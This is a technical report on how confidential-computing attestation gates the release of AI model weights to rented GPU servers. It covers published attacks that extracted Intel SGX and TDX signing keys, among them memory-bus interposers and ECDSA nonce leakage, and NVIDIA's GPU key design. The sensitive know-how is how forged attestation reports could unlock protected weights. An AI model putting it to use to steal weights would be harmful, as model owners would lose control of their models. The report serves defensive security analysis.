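# What stolen SGX attestation keys imply for confidential GPUs that protect model weights

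## How attestation decides who receives the model weights

Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that protect data while a program is using it. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can compute on it, and whoever administers the machine can then normally read it. Intel and AMD sell server processors that hold the decrypted data in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's operator. NVIDIA's Hopper generation extended this to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most large AI models run.

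AI companies want this to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner. A GPU cannot use weights while they are encrypted. Techniques for computing on encrypted data are not yet usable at the scale of AI inference, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. An owner who runs a model on someone else's machine therefore has to get the plaintext weights into the chip without letting the chip's operator see them.

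The owner of model weights cannot tell from a distance whether a machine's isolation is switched on. Remote attestation addresses this by giving the owner a signed report meant to prove which hardware and software is running. The machine signs the report with a key stored inside it, and researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys from Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early and much-studied trusted execution environment (TEE). Whether the same kind of theft would let an attacker obtain weights protected by confidential GPUs depends on what the owner checks before releasing the weights.

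### The running example

A company owns a model and rents a GPU server from an operator it does not want to trust. It encrypts the weights and copies them to the server, but leaves the decryption key with a key broker, a service that releases the key only after an attestation report passes its checks. The company is the relying party, the one that checks the report and decides whether to trust the machine.

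NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture close to this, in which a model arrives at a customer's data centre fully encrypted and becomes readable only after a key-release service has verified the evidence. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, to protect proprietary weights on business premises, though this is a seller's account of its own customers. The idea is older than the products. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues list protecting a machine-learning model from the customer who holds the device as a standard use case in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general framework for attestation.

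A TEE can be an enclave, which holds one program (as in SGX), or a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system (as in Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP). The server in the example runs a CVM. As the CVM starts, the platform computes hashes of the software loaded into it. These hashes are the CVM's measurements, and changing one byte of the software gives a different hash.

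The exchange below combines Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design for key release with the GPU checks that Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by instrumenting NVIDIA's drivers on an H100 server.

1. The CVM opens an encrypted channel to the broker, and the broker sends back a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has never used before.
2. Software in the CVM generates a fresh key pair. The private half stays in the CVM's protected memory.
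3. The CPU side produces an attestation report, which Intel calls a quote. It contains the measurements, the nonce and the public half of the fresh key pair, all under one signature.
4. NVIDIA's driver, running in the CVM, fetches a second report from the GPU. This one holds 64 measurement records along with details that identify the firmware and driver, and the GPU signs it.
5. The broker checks both signatures, checks that the nonces match, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. For the GPU those values come from a reference integrity manifest (RIM), the maker's signed list of the measurements a sound device should report.
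6. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the public key from the CPU's report and sends it over.
7. The CVM recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and passes them across.

Step 6 is important because the broker cannot inspect the machine directly. It encrypts the secret to whatever public key is in a report it has accepted, so anyone who can get it to accept a report they forged receives the key to the weights.

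The broker often leaves the checking in step 5 to a verifier, a service that checks reports and returns a result. Intel (2026) describes a combined check in which its Trust Authority service verifies the CPU's quote, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, and puts both results into one signed token. If NVIDIA's service is down, Trust Authority returns no token. An operator can install a local GPU verifier instead, but it still fetches the manifests and the certificate status from NVIDIA. The chipmakers therefore still take part in the check when the chips are in use.

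According to NVIDIA, the attestation handshake typically happens once, at startup. The broker cannot take back a key it has released, even if the attestation report later turns out to be false.

A program loses the contents of its protected memory when it restarts. To recover a secret, it can attest again or decrypt a copy that it saved to disk earlier. That copy is encrypted with a sealing key, which is derived from the chip and the enclave's identity. The same enclave on the same chip can derive the key again, and nothing else should be able to. Sealing keys never sign reports, so a thief who has one can read stored files but can't use it to deceive a remote broker, which would take a signing key.

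### The keys behind the signatures

A valid signature on an attestation report shows only that the signer holds the matching private key, called the attestation key. The broker also needs a reason to believe that the signer is a real chip, which is the purpose of an endorsement key. This report uses that term for any device-specific key that the maker has certified and that is used to certify an attestation key. Intel's is the provisioning certification key (PCK). Each CPU has one, which serves both SGX and TDX. NVIDIA's is the device identity key (DIK), which the company burns into each GPU's fuses at manufacture.

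The broker uses a certificate chain to connect the attestation key to the maker. The endorsement key signs a certificate for the attestation key, the maker signs a certificate for the endorsement key, and the signatures continue up to a root certificate that the verifier already has a copy of. NVIDIA's chain has five certificates. The verifier checks every link in the chain and whether the maker has revoked any of the certificates.

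Under this arrangement, the owner does not need to know each chip in advance. The owner trusts the maker's root and, through it, accepts any device the maker has certified. This also makes a stolen endorsement key more useful to an attacker than a stolen attestation key. An attacker can sign false reports with a stolen attestation key, but a stolen endorsement key lets them certify new attestation keys at will and sign false reports with those.

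### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine beside it

A confidential GPU is a GPU running in a mode that shields its memory and traffic from the host and attests to its own state. As far as outsiders can test, the shielding works. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that simulates a hostile administrator by reading the whole 16-megabyte window through which a host normally sees an H100's control registers. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, and only 1,042 fields returned something other than zero or an error. The firewall that blocks these reads also blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 fields do.

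With NVIDIA's product, the owner needs to attest the CPU as well as the GPU. By NVIDIA's own description, the decryption key goes into the CVM, which is where the weights first exist in plaintext. Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA's confidential mode "cannot operate independently". The CVM holds all the sensitive code and data before any of it reaches the GPU, and it has full privileges to configure the GPU.

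The CVM also holds the keys that encrypt traffic between the CPU and GPU. The operator controls the path between the two chips (PCIe), so everything sent over it has to be encrypted. At startup, NVIDIA's driver and a control processor on the GPU negotiate a shared secret, from which both sides derive all the keys for their traffic. An H100 has six keys for that control processor, six for a security processor, and 32 for the engines that copy data in bulk. An attacker inside the CVM has the CPU's copy of every key. Intel likewise says in its documentation that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, and recommends attesting both chips together.

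A confidential GPU does not inherently need a TEE on the CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the CPU forwards encrypted files that it cannot read. NVIDIA's design does rely on a CPU TEE. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of about 1 to 3 percent of inference throughput with this design on well-configured servers. Both work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the design was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

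The security question matters more here because the trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware, firmware and software that must all be sound for the protection to hold, now includes the CPU's TEE and its record of flaws. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on weaknesses in SEV-SNP and TDX. Even when the weights are on the GPU, their protection depends on two chips from two companies, and a failure on the CPU side is enough to expose them.

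### What a valid report supports

People tend to conclude from a passing attestation report that the hardware is genuine, the software is as expected, and someone trustworthy has the machine. The signature supports the first two conclusions but is no evidence of who has the machine.

Intel's documentation includes a sample token for a server with Blackwell GPUs. For each GPU, the token lists the model and a unique identifier, and it confirms that the certificate chain is valid and unrevoked, the report's signature verifies, and the nonce matches. These fields are evidence that the hardware is genuine. The token also records that secure boot is on, debugging is off, and the driver and firmware match NVIDIA's manifests. These fields, together with the virtual machine's measurements in the CPU's quote, are evidence that the server is running the expected software. The GPU entries have no field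 for the building or country the GPU is in, or for who has physical access to it.

A matching hash shows that the program is the one the owner approved, but not that it is safe, because the approved code may have bugs. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code among the things its design does not protect against. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the parties to be able to audit the source code and, ideally, to rebuild the program and get an identical binary, since otherwise nobody can tell which code an expected hash represents.

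NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. Intel (2025) also excludes attacks that tap the wiring between processor and memory. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation does not address a machine's physical location. The paper is promoting its own location check, but the sample token supports this point.

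This exclusion seems to fit poorly with the reference architecture. NVIDIA proposes the design for servers in environments that the customer controls, including the customer's own premises, yet the customer is one of the parties from whom the owner wants to hide the weights. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch across the field: makers design server TEEs on the assumption that the operator provides physical security, but many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. The exclusion also seems at odds with the strictest advice on weights. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research organisation RAND calls for TEEs with protection against physical attack wherever an owner must keep dangerous models from state-level thieves.

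Birkholz and colleagues note, in general terms, that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may need to trust only particular devices. A manufacturer's endorsement is not necessarily enough to authorise the release of anything. The owner of the weights can restrict trust in this way only with some independent knowledge of who has custody of which machine.

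Contracts and guards that control custody of a machine also help protect its attestation, because someone with physical access can steal the signing keys. Chuang and colleagues built an interposer, a circuit board placed between a processor and its memory, for under $1,000 and used it to extract the PCK from an Intel server that Intel's own status check rated fully up to date. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. A signature is evidence of genuine hardware and expected software only while the keys stay secret, which depends partly on custody, and the report does not cover custody.

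In the running example, someone with such a key doesn't need a TEE. On an ordinary computer, they generate a key pair and write a report that contains the public half, the broker's nonce and the measurements that the owner expects. They can find out the measurements because the program inside the TEE is normally not secret, and a genuine report would show them anyway. They then use the stolen key to certify an attestation key, sign the report with that attestation key and send it to the broker, where it passes the CPU half of step 5.

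The forged attestation still lacks a GPU report, which a PCK cannot sign. The broker may also serve only machines on a list, or Intel may have revoked the key by then. The holder of one leaked signing key might therefore obtain this owner's weights, the weights of every owner whose broker trusts the same maker, or only a forged CPU report that cannot release any weights by itself.

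## How signing keys were taken out of SGX and its successor

To forge a report, an attacker needs a signing key from a real Intel chip. SGX handles these keys in software. The quoting enclave, one of a few special enclaves that Intel writes and signs, uses the attestation key to sign quotes. The key is in memory whenever the enclave signs, so someone who can read enclave memory can take it.

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) extracted an SGX attestation key through a flaw inside the processor. *SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, 2020) used a different processor flaw to extract a key from a machine that had Intel's fixes for the first flaw.

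Two later attacks tapped the wires between the processor and its memory. In September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, which took an SGX attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A month later, Chuang and colleagues, most of whom had worked on WireTap, published TEE.fail, which took the PCK.

| | Foreshadow (2018) | SGAxe (2020) | WireTap (September 2025) | TEE.fail (October 2025) |
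|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key taken | Attestation key, by way of a sealing key | Attestation key, by way of a sealing key | Attestation key | PCK |
| Route | Speculative reads from the processor's cache | Data leaking from the cache into an internal buffer | Encrypted traffic to DDR4 memory | Encrypted traffic to DDR5 memory |
| Access needed | Running a program on the machine; administrator rights make the attack stronger | Administrator rights | Physical access and control of the host's software | Physical access and control of the host's software |
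| Cost | Software only | Software only | Needs an interposer | Under $1,000, including an interposer |
| Can an update close the leak? | Yes, microcode and operating-system updates | Yes, a microcode update | No | No |

Daniel Genkin co-wrote all four papers, so they are not independent of one another. But other groups have confirmed both routes. A team at KU Leuven found the Foreshadow flaw independently of Genkin's team and reported it to Intel first. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built another interposer attack on SGX, called Battering RAM. Intel accepts that both Battering RAM and WireTap can reach attestation keys.

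### Foreshadow and the processor's cache

In speculative execution, a modern processor starts on later instructions before it has finished checking whether an earlier one may proceed, and discards the results if the check fails. But data that the discarded instructions touched stays in the cache, the small, fast memory inside the chip. A program can find out what is in the cache by timing its own reads, since cached data arrives sooner.

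SGX should prevent leaks of this kind, because when a program outside an enclave tries to read the enclave's memory, the processor returns a dummy value, even to instructions that it will later discard. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a way around this. The attacker marks the page of memory as absent, so the access fails before the processor substitutes the dummy value. The processor still works out the physical address, and if the data at that address is in the innermost cache, the processor passes the real byte to the instructions that follow.

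Those instructions use the byte, a number from 0 to 255, to choose and read one of 256 slots in an array. The processor then discards the instructions, but the chosen slot is now in the cache. The attacker times a read of every slot, and the number of the fastest slot is the secret byte.

This attack works only if the secret is in the innermost cache in plaintext, and the operating system can put it there. SGX lets the operating system move enclave pages out to ordinary memory in encrypted form and bring them back later. When a page comes back, the processor decrypts it and leaves all of it in the cache. An attacker with administrator rights can therefore read an enclave that isn't running, however carefully its code was written. The basic attack needs no administrator rights, so another customer on the same cloud server could attempt it.

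Van Bulck and colleagues then attacked Intel's own enclaves. They recovered a sealing key, used it to decrypt the attestation key stored on the machine's disk, and signed counterfeit reports, which Intel's attestation service approved. They say Intel received the first report of the flaw on 3 January 2018 and confirmed that it affected all SGX-enabled Core processors in the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations. The fix required changes to operating systems and to microcode, the low-level code inside a processor that its maker can update after sale.

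### SGAxe, from the sealing key to the attestation key

Fixing Foreshadow did not end this kind of leak. For SGAxe, van Schaik and colleagues used an Intel Core i9-9900K, which has hardware protection against Foreshadow, with the latest microcode installed. Intel's attestation server rated the machine as trusted. The researchers enabled one processor feature that operating systems disable by default on these machines. Intel still considered that configuration safe for SGX, which is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system.

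The attestation key was on the disk because, at the time, one of Intel's enclaves obtained it with the help of an Intel server, encrypted it with a sealing key and gave the file to the operating system to store. The processor derived the sealing key from a secret in the chip, the chip's security version and the identity of the enclave's signer. Because Intel had also signed the quoting enclave, that enclave could derive the same sealing key and decrypt the file whenever it had to sign. An attacker who controlled the operating system already had the encrypted file and needed only the sealing key.

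SGAxe began by reading that sealing key. The quoting enclave erases the key from memory immediately after using it, so the researchers had to stop the enclave before then. They did this by blocking access to a page of code that the enclave was about to need. One of Intel's own countermeasures helped by making functions inside the enclave return through a shared routine. The researchers blocked that routine, which stopped the enclave just after it had prepared the key, and they never let it continue.

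They then moved the page that held the key in and out of memory, as in Foreshadow, so that a decrypted copy kept appearing in the cache. When they forced the copy out of the cache, it passed through a small buffer inside the processor, which they could sample using a separate flaw. They called this way of reading data CacheOut. The enclave had stopped for good, so no defence in its own code could interfere.

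Encryption software expands a 128-bit key into 176 bytes before using it. The researchers recovered on average about 84 percent of those bytes correctly from the samples, but did not know which ones were wrong. Each byte of the expanded key follows from two earlier ones, so they could test candidate bytes against each other and discard those that did not fit. The 176 bytes fall into blocks of 16, and any complete block determines the whole key. The calculation took seconds on an ordinary laptop.

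With the sealing key, they could decrypt the stored file and extract the attestation key. A check value in the file confirmed that they had decrypted it correctly.

To test the key, the researchers wrote a report for an enclave that did not exist, with the words "This enclave should not be trusted" in place of the measurement. They signed the report and sent it to Intel's server, which returned OK. A second computer, which could not pass attestation because of a problem with its graphics unit, passed with the stolen key because Intel's server identified it as the first machine.

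Version 3 of Intel's attestation interface returned the OK answer. Version 4 would have added a warning that the enclave might need extra software hardening. But that warning applied to nearly all Intel machines then available, and van Schaik and colleagues expected relying parties to accept it, as the messaging service Signal already did. The researchers had told Intel about the leak in October 2019, and Intel scheduled a microcode update for 9 June 2020.

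### Why Intel gave up stronger memory encryption

Foreshadow and SGAxe extracted data that the processor had already decrypted. The processor encrypts enclave data before sending it off the chip to the memory modules. In early SGX chips, the encryption engine kept a counter for each block of memory and a tree of check values over the counters. The counter changed with every write, so the same data produced a different ciphertext each time. The tree let the processor detect whether someone had altered a block or replaced it with an old copy. In 2019, Van Bulck and colleagues still listed probes on the memory bus among the attacks that enclaves resisted.

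Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that memory addresses travelled unencrypted, so someone physically observing the bus could follow which parts of memory an enclave was reading. The observer doesn't see the data itself, but can learn secrets when a program's reads depend on them. Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

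The tree became a burden when Intel moved SGX from personal computers to large servers. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in 2021, explains the decision. Developers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, which needed far more protected memory. Intel could store more counters on the chip, but protected memory would grow only in proportion to that storage. It could also add levels to the tree, each of which would multiply the protected memory by eight, but the processor would have to fetch more of the tree, and the tree itself takes up memory that the server's owner has paid for.

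Intel removed the integrity tree, so protecting memory added only a small delay for encryption. Chuang and colleagues say the aim was to increase encrypted memory about two thousandfold, from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

Johnson and colleagues disclosed the loss of security in a table comparing the old and new designs. Against software attacks, the new design keeps data secret, protects it from alteration and blocks the replay of old data, as the old one did. Against hardware attacks, it doesn't protect against alteration or replay, and it keeps data secret only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once and doesn't watch while the system changes the data. A probe on the memory bus lets an attacker keep watching. WireTap exploited this weakness, which Intel had described four years earlier.

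Intel added a defence that hides ciphertext, but only from software. The processor attaches a marker bit to each line of enclave memory. If software outside the enclave reads a marked line, the processor returns a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. Someone tapping the wires between the processor and memory bypasses this check and can read the ciphertext directly.

### How repeated ciphertexts expose a private key

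The encryption that Intel kept, AES-XTS, is deterministic. Under one key, the same plaintext at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The address is an input to the encryption, so the same value normally encrypts differently at another address, but an observer who watches a single address can tell when a value repeats.

If a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to the same address, the observer sees the same two ciphertexts recur but can't decrypt them. Once they learn which one means "yes", they can read every later answer. The method works whenever only a few values are possible, because the observer can match each ciphertext to its value. It doesn't work directly on a long random key, which has far too many possible values to list. The attacks therefore targeted a calculation that breaks a long secret number into short pieces.

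That calculation is part of ECDSA, the signature scheme behind Intel's current quotes. The signer has a private key d. For every signature it also picks a fresh secret number k, which it must use only once. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer computes r from k and some public constants, and then computes s:

s = k⁻¹·(h + r·d) mod n

Here h is a hash of the message and n is a large public number. "Mod n" means taking the remainder after division by n, and k⁻¹ is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k. Someone who knows k can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

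d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n

Anyone with the signed message and the signature knows h, r, s and n, so a single leaked k lets them compute the private key.

As a small example, let n = 23, h = 3, r = 10 and s = 10, and suppose an attacker has learned that k = 5. Then s·k − h = 50 − 3 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The inverse of r is 7, because 10 × 7 = 70 also leaves a remainder of 1, so d = 1 × 7 = 7. Signing with this key gives the same signature, since h + r·d = 73 leaves a remainder of 4, the inverse of k is 14, and 14 × 4 = 56 leaves a remainder of 10, which is s. With n = 23, an attacker could try every possible key. A real n has about 78 digits, so trying them all is infeasible and the attacker needs k.

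Memory traffic can reveal k while the signer computes r. In this step, the signer multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by k, and it processes k a few bits at a time to save time. It first builds a table with one entry for every value that a group of bits can take. Then it looks up the entry for each group in k and uses it in the calculation. With four-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k needs 64 lookups.

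Each lookup places one of those 16 table entries in memory. If the software always uses the same address, only 16 ciphertexts can appear there. An observer who knows which ciphertext belongs to which entry can follow the lookups and recover k four bits at a time. Chuang and colleagues did this and recovered an Intel signing key from a single signing operation.

Programmers often write signing code to run in constant time so that its duration reveals nothing about the secret, but this doesn't protect against an observer who compares the contents of memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a constant-time routine in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine on one of AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD had added a feature to these processors that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but it doesn't hide ciphertext from someone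 reading the wires between the processor and memory.

### What WireTap and TEE.fail obtained

WireTap targeted third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory and extracted the quoting enclave's attestation key. Its passive interposer reads memory traffic without changing it. The researchers then used forged quotes against services that rely on SGX. According to SecurityWeek, they obtained encryption keys from the blockchain networks Phala and Secret and could decrypt contract data across the network.

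Reported extraction times differ because they measure different things. SecurityWeek reports that WireTap extracted the key within 45 minutes, apparently counting from when the interposer was in place. Chuang and colleagues say that TEE.fail needs one signing operation, which is a count, not a duration. The "seconds" reported for SGAxe cover only the final calculation, after the researchers had collected their data. These figures suggest that an attacker with a working set-up needs little time at the machine, but they don't include the time it takes to prepare one.

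TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Chuang and colleagues tested a fifth-generation Xeon, and Intel's notice about their work also lists the fourth generation and Xeon 6 as affected. The researchers attacked Intel's provisioning certification enclave, which uses the PCK to certify attestation keys. TDX depends on the same enclave, so a leak from this one small SGX program was enough to break attestation for both SGX and TDX.

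Intel's verifier rated the attacked server UpToDate, the status for a fully updated and trusted platform. It gives TDX quotes forged with that server's PCK the same status, because the key's certificate belongs to a fully updated machine.

The researchers tried the forgery on BuilderNet, a system on the Ethereum blockchain that uses TDX to keep its operators from seeing or exploiting users' transactions. They found that a dishonest operator could extract the system's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also got workloads that had no TEE protection to pass a check for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

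The low price of the equipment changes who might try to extract a signing key. Chuang and colleagues bought secondhand parts and an outdated signal recorder for less than one percent of the earlier $170,000 estimate. They also needed the expertise to work out how the processor distributes addresses across its memory modules, and to modify the operating system so that the enclave's data passed the probe when they needed it. A server's operator already has the necessary physical access and administrator rights, and would lack only this expertise.

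The chipmakers do not dispute the findings. Intel does not plan to list WireTap in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because it regards physical attacks on this encryption as out of scope. It kept that position after TEE.fail. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

### Leaks that microcode can close and leaks that last

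Foreshadow and SGAxe exploited errors in how particular processors behave, which Intel could correct with microcode. Intel also ties each PCK to the processor's security version, so an updated machine can receive a new key and relying parties can refuse machines that have not updated (a process called TCB recovery). An update cannot take back a key that someone has already copied, and it may not protect against the next flaw. SGAxe, for example, worked on a machine with every countermeasure Intel had published. But once Intel closes a leak, an attacker can't use it to steal the replacement key.

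WireTap and TEE.fail exploit memory encryption that is working as Intel designed it. Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine in current processors with microcode, so the leak will last as long as the hardware stays in use. If Intel revoked a stolen PCK and gave the same machine a new one, an operator with an interposer could extract the new one in the same way.

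Intel could rewrite the signing code in its own enclaves so that k no longer appears as a series of repeated values. This might protect the PCK, but other secrets would still cross the same wires. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on the Secret network by taking a private key directly from the network's own enclave, without attacking Intel's enclaves. That key gave them the master key that protects contract data across the whole network. Every program that handles secrets in a TEE would need its own defence.

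Intel offers a memory encryption mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that also checks whether data has been changed. Intel recommends this mode against attacks such as Battering RAM, which redirects memory accesses to gain control over protected data. The check can't detect a passive interposer, because a passive interposer doesn't change any data. Chuang and colleagues call for further research into encryption that avoids repeated ciphertexts and still scales to large memories. Such encryption would require new processors.

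The company in the running example can manage a known processor flaw, because its broker can require the version that fixes it. No such version exists for the bus attacks, and a machine with a probe on its memory reports the same UpToDate status as any other. The operator can carry out these attacks but a remote intruder can't, because they require physical access to the machine. An operator could take a GPU's identity key in the same way only if that key, or any number that reveals it, crosses wires that a probe can reach.

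## Where a GPU keeps its identity key

NVIDIA stores a GPU's device identity key (DIK) in fuses on the chip. The factory can set each fuse only once, so the key is permanent. NVIDIA says it keeps the matching public key to issue the device's certificate. If the design works as described, the private key never leaves the chip, so a probe on the server's wiring cannot record it.

The DIK is in the GPU's silicon, not in its firmware as people sometimes say, and it stays the same whatever firmware the GPU loads. Firmware is the low-level code that a device loads when it starts. The GPU gets its firmware from a memory chip on the board and from files that come with the driver, and an attacker who controls the server can try to replace it. Firmware does play a part in attestation, because the GPU derives its attestation key partly from the firmware it has started, and firmware then uses that key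 to sign reports.

### What outsiders know about the design

NVIDIA has not published a full specification, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed the design from NVIDIA's patents, drivers and talks, and from a forum post by one of its engineers. They compared what they recorded from modified drivers with passages in the patents. They could not watch the code running inside the GPU, so their account of the chip's interior is partly inference.

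Their sources also disagree about which processor handles attestation. Gu and colleagues report that the patents assign it to a security processor called SEC2. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) instead assigned it to the foundation security processor (FSP). Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is fair if the owner only has to decide whether to trust the GPU as a whole. The choice of processor matters more for estimating how hard the key is to steal, because an attacker has to break into whichever processor can reach the fuses.

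### From power-on to a signed report

The GPU has several small processors for security and management, separate from the cores that run AI models. The FSP starts first. The GPU system processor (GSP) starts next. It manages the chip and negotiates the keys for the chip's traffic with the CPU. SEC2 starts third and handles much of the security work in confidential mode. Under secure boot, each processor runs only code that NVIDIA has signed.

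1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip made by Microchip checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's boot ROM, code that nobody can change after manufacture, checks it as well.
2. NVIDIA's driver copies the GSP's firmware into ordinary, unprotected memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first part, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies in this first part and runs it only if the signature is valid.
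4. The first part loads the rest of the firmware into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.
5. The GPU combines a secret from its fuses with measurements of the firmware to derive the attestation key.
6. The GPU uses the DIK to sign a certificate for the public half of the attestation key.

The host can tamper with the firmware while it is in unprotected memory, but the signature check should then fail. Steps 2 to 4 are the best documented, because the driver takes part in them and its code is open source. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the same exchange. Steps 5 and 6 happen inside the chip, where outsiders can't see them. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system that attests the CPU and GPU together, describes them in much the same way. The details also vary by generation, and the driver's code suggests that on Blackwell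 the GSP can start through SEC2 instead of the FSP.

Because of step 5, a GPU that starts different firmware should get a different attestation key. If a flaw in one firmware version exposes that key, a firmware update gives the GPU a new one, but no update can replace the DIK.

Five certificates link the attestation key to NVIDIA: the root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation certificates. NVIDIA's provisioner, a certificate authority, signs the device identity certificate. The verifier gets the device identity and attestation certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver. It discards the driver's copy of the root and uses its own, because an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it.

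### How the verifier checks the measurements

The GPU's report has 64 measurement records, each containing a hash of some component or setting. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides, the measurements cover fuse settings (such as whether debugging is possible), the firmware on the board, the code that the driver loads, the state of the firewalls after startup, and some settings that can change while the GPU is running.

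The report also shows which mode the GPU is in. NVIDIA provides a developer mode in which the driver follows the same steps as in confidential mode but the protections are off. A broker that could not distinguish the two modes might release weights to an unprotected GPU.

To find the expected hashes, the verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report (the VBIOS is the firmware on the GPU's board). It downloads the matching reference integrity manifests (RIMs) from NVIDIA and checks their signatures, using a separate certificate chain and again its own copy of the root. It then compares each record with the values the manifests allow. If any record does not match, the GPU fails the check; otherwise, the user can set the GPU to its ready state and start running programs.

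A GPU can fail the check without having been attacked. NVIDIA can repair some H100s with faulty memory by setting more fuses, which permanently switches off the bad channels. This changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the repair and may report a mismatch. An operator could therefore truthfully blame a failed check on a repair, and the owner would need to look at the details before deciding whether to believe that explanation.

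A passing check can also leave parts of the system unverified, particularly on servers with several GPUs working together. On Blackwell servers, a host program called Fabric Manager sets up the switches that connect the GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can verify the CPU's evidence and each GPU's mode, but the evidence does not yet cover the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routes it sets in the switches.

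### Keys that change with the firmware

NVIDIA's network cards derive keys from firmware in a similar way, and their design is better documented. They follow the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. A DICE device starts with a secret that is unique to the chip. Before it runs the first piece of changeable code, it hashes that code and combines the hash with the secret:

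next secret = F(current secret, hash of the next code)

F is a one-way function, so the next piece of code cannot use its own secret to work out the earlier one. The device also blocks access to the original secret until it restarts. Changing the code changes its hash, which changes its secret and every key derived from that secret.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of six certificates on BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor. NVIDIA supplies the first three with the card's software image and writes the fourth into protected memory during production. The card creates the last two each time it starts and keeps them in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable code, and the sixth contains a hash of the main firmware. The card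 signs its measurements with the sixth certificate's private key.

A verifier can therefore tell from the certificates which firmware had access to the signing key. If that firmware has a known flaw, the verifier can reject the key without relying on any measurement signed by it. Gu and colleagues say only that the GPU's attestation certificate holds the public attestation key. If the certificate contains no firmware hash, a thief with an old attestation key could sign a report listing newer firmware, and the verifier could not use the certificate to detect the forgery.

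### Signing on a shared CPU and on a separate processor

Fuses alone do not make a GPU's keys safer than Intel's. SGX keys also come from a secret in the chip, but the Foreshadow and SGAxe attacks could read keys derived from that secret in the memory of Intel's enclaves, without needing the secret itself.

SGX's signing enclaves run on the same CPU cores as other programs and keep their working data in memory modules outside the processor. The GPU signs on a security processor that does not run customers' programs, and the GPU's main memory is inside the same package as the chip. An attacker therefore can't repeat the SGX attacks by running code on a shared core or putting an interposer in a memory slot.

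That comparison still depends on details that NVIDIA has not published. The H100's identity key is an elliptic-curve key, like Intel's. If the GPU signs with ECDSA, anyone who learned the random number k behind one signature could compute the key. Gu and colleagues found that the main GSP firmware runs from GPU memory, but they could not see where the signing code keeps k.

### How AMD's security processor lost its keys

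AMD's server processors have a separate security processor, a small core with its own memory that runs AMD's firmware. It manages the encryption keys of confidential virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. It is the closest precedent for NVIDIA's design. Researchers have extracted its secrets both by tampering with the hardware and by using software alone.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes the hardware attack. When the security processor starts, its boot ROM loads a public key from a flash chip and compares the key's hash with a value in the ROM. If the two match, it uses the key to check the rest of the firmware. The researchers put their own public key on the flash chip and lowered the processor's supply voltage for an instant during the comparison. Most attempts failed, but occasionally the voltage drop made the ROM accept their key,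 and the processor then ran firmware that the researchers had signed.

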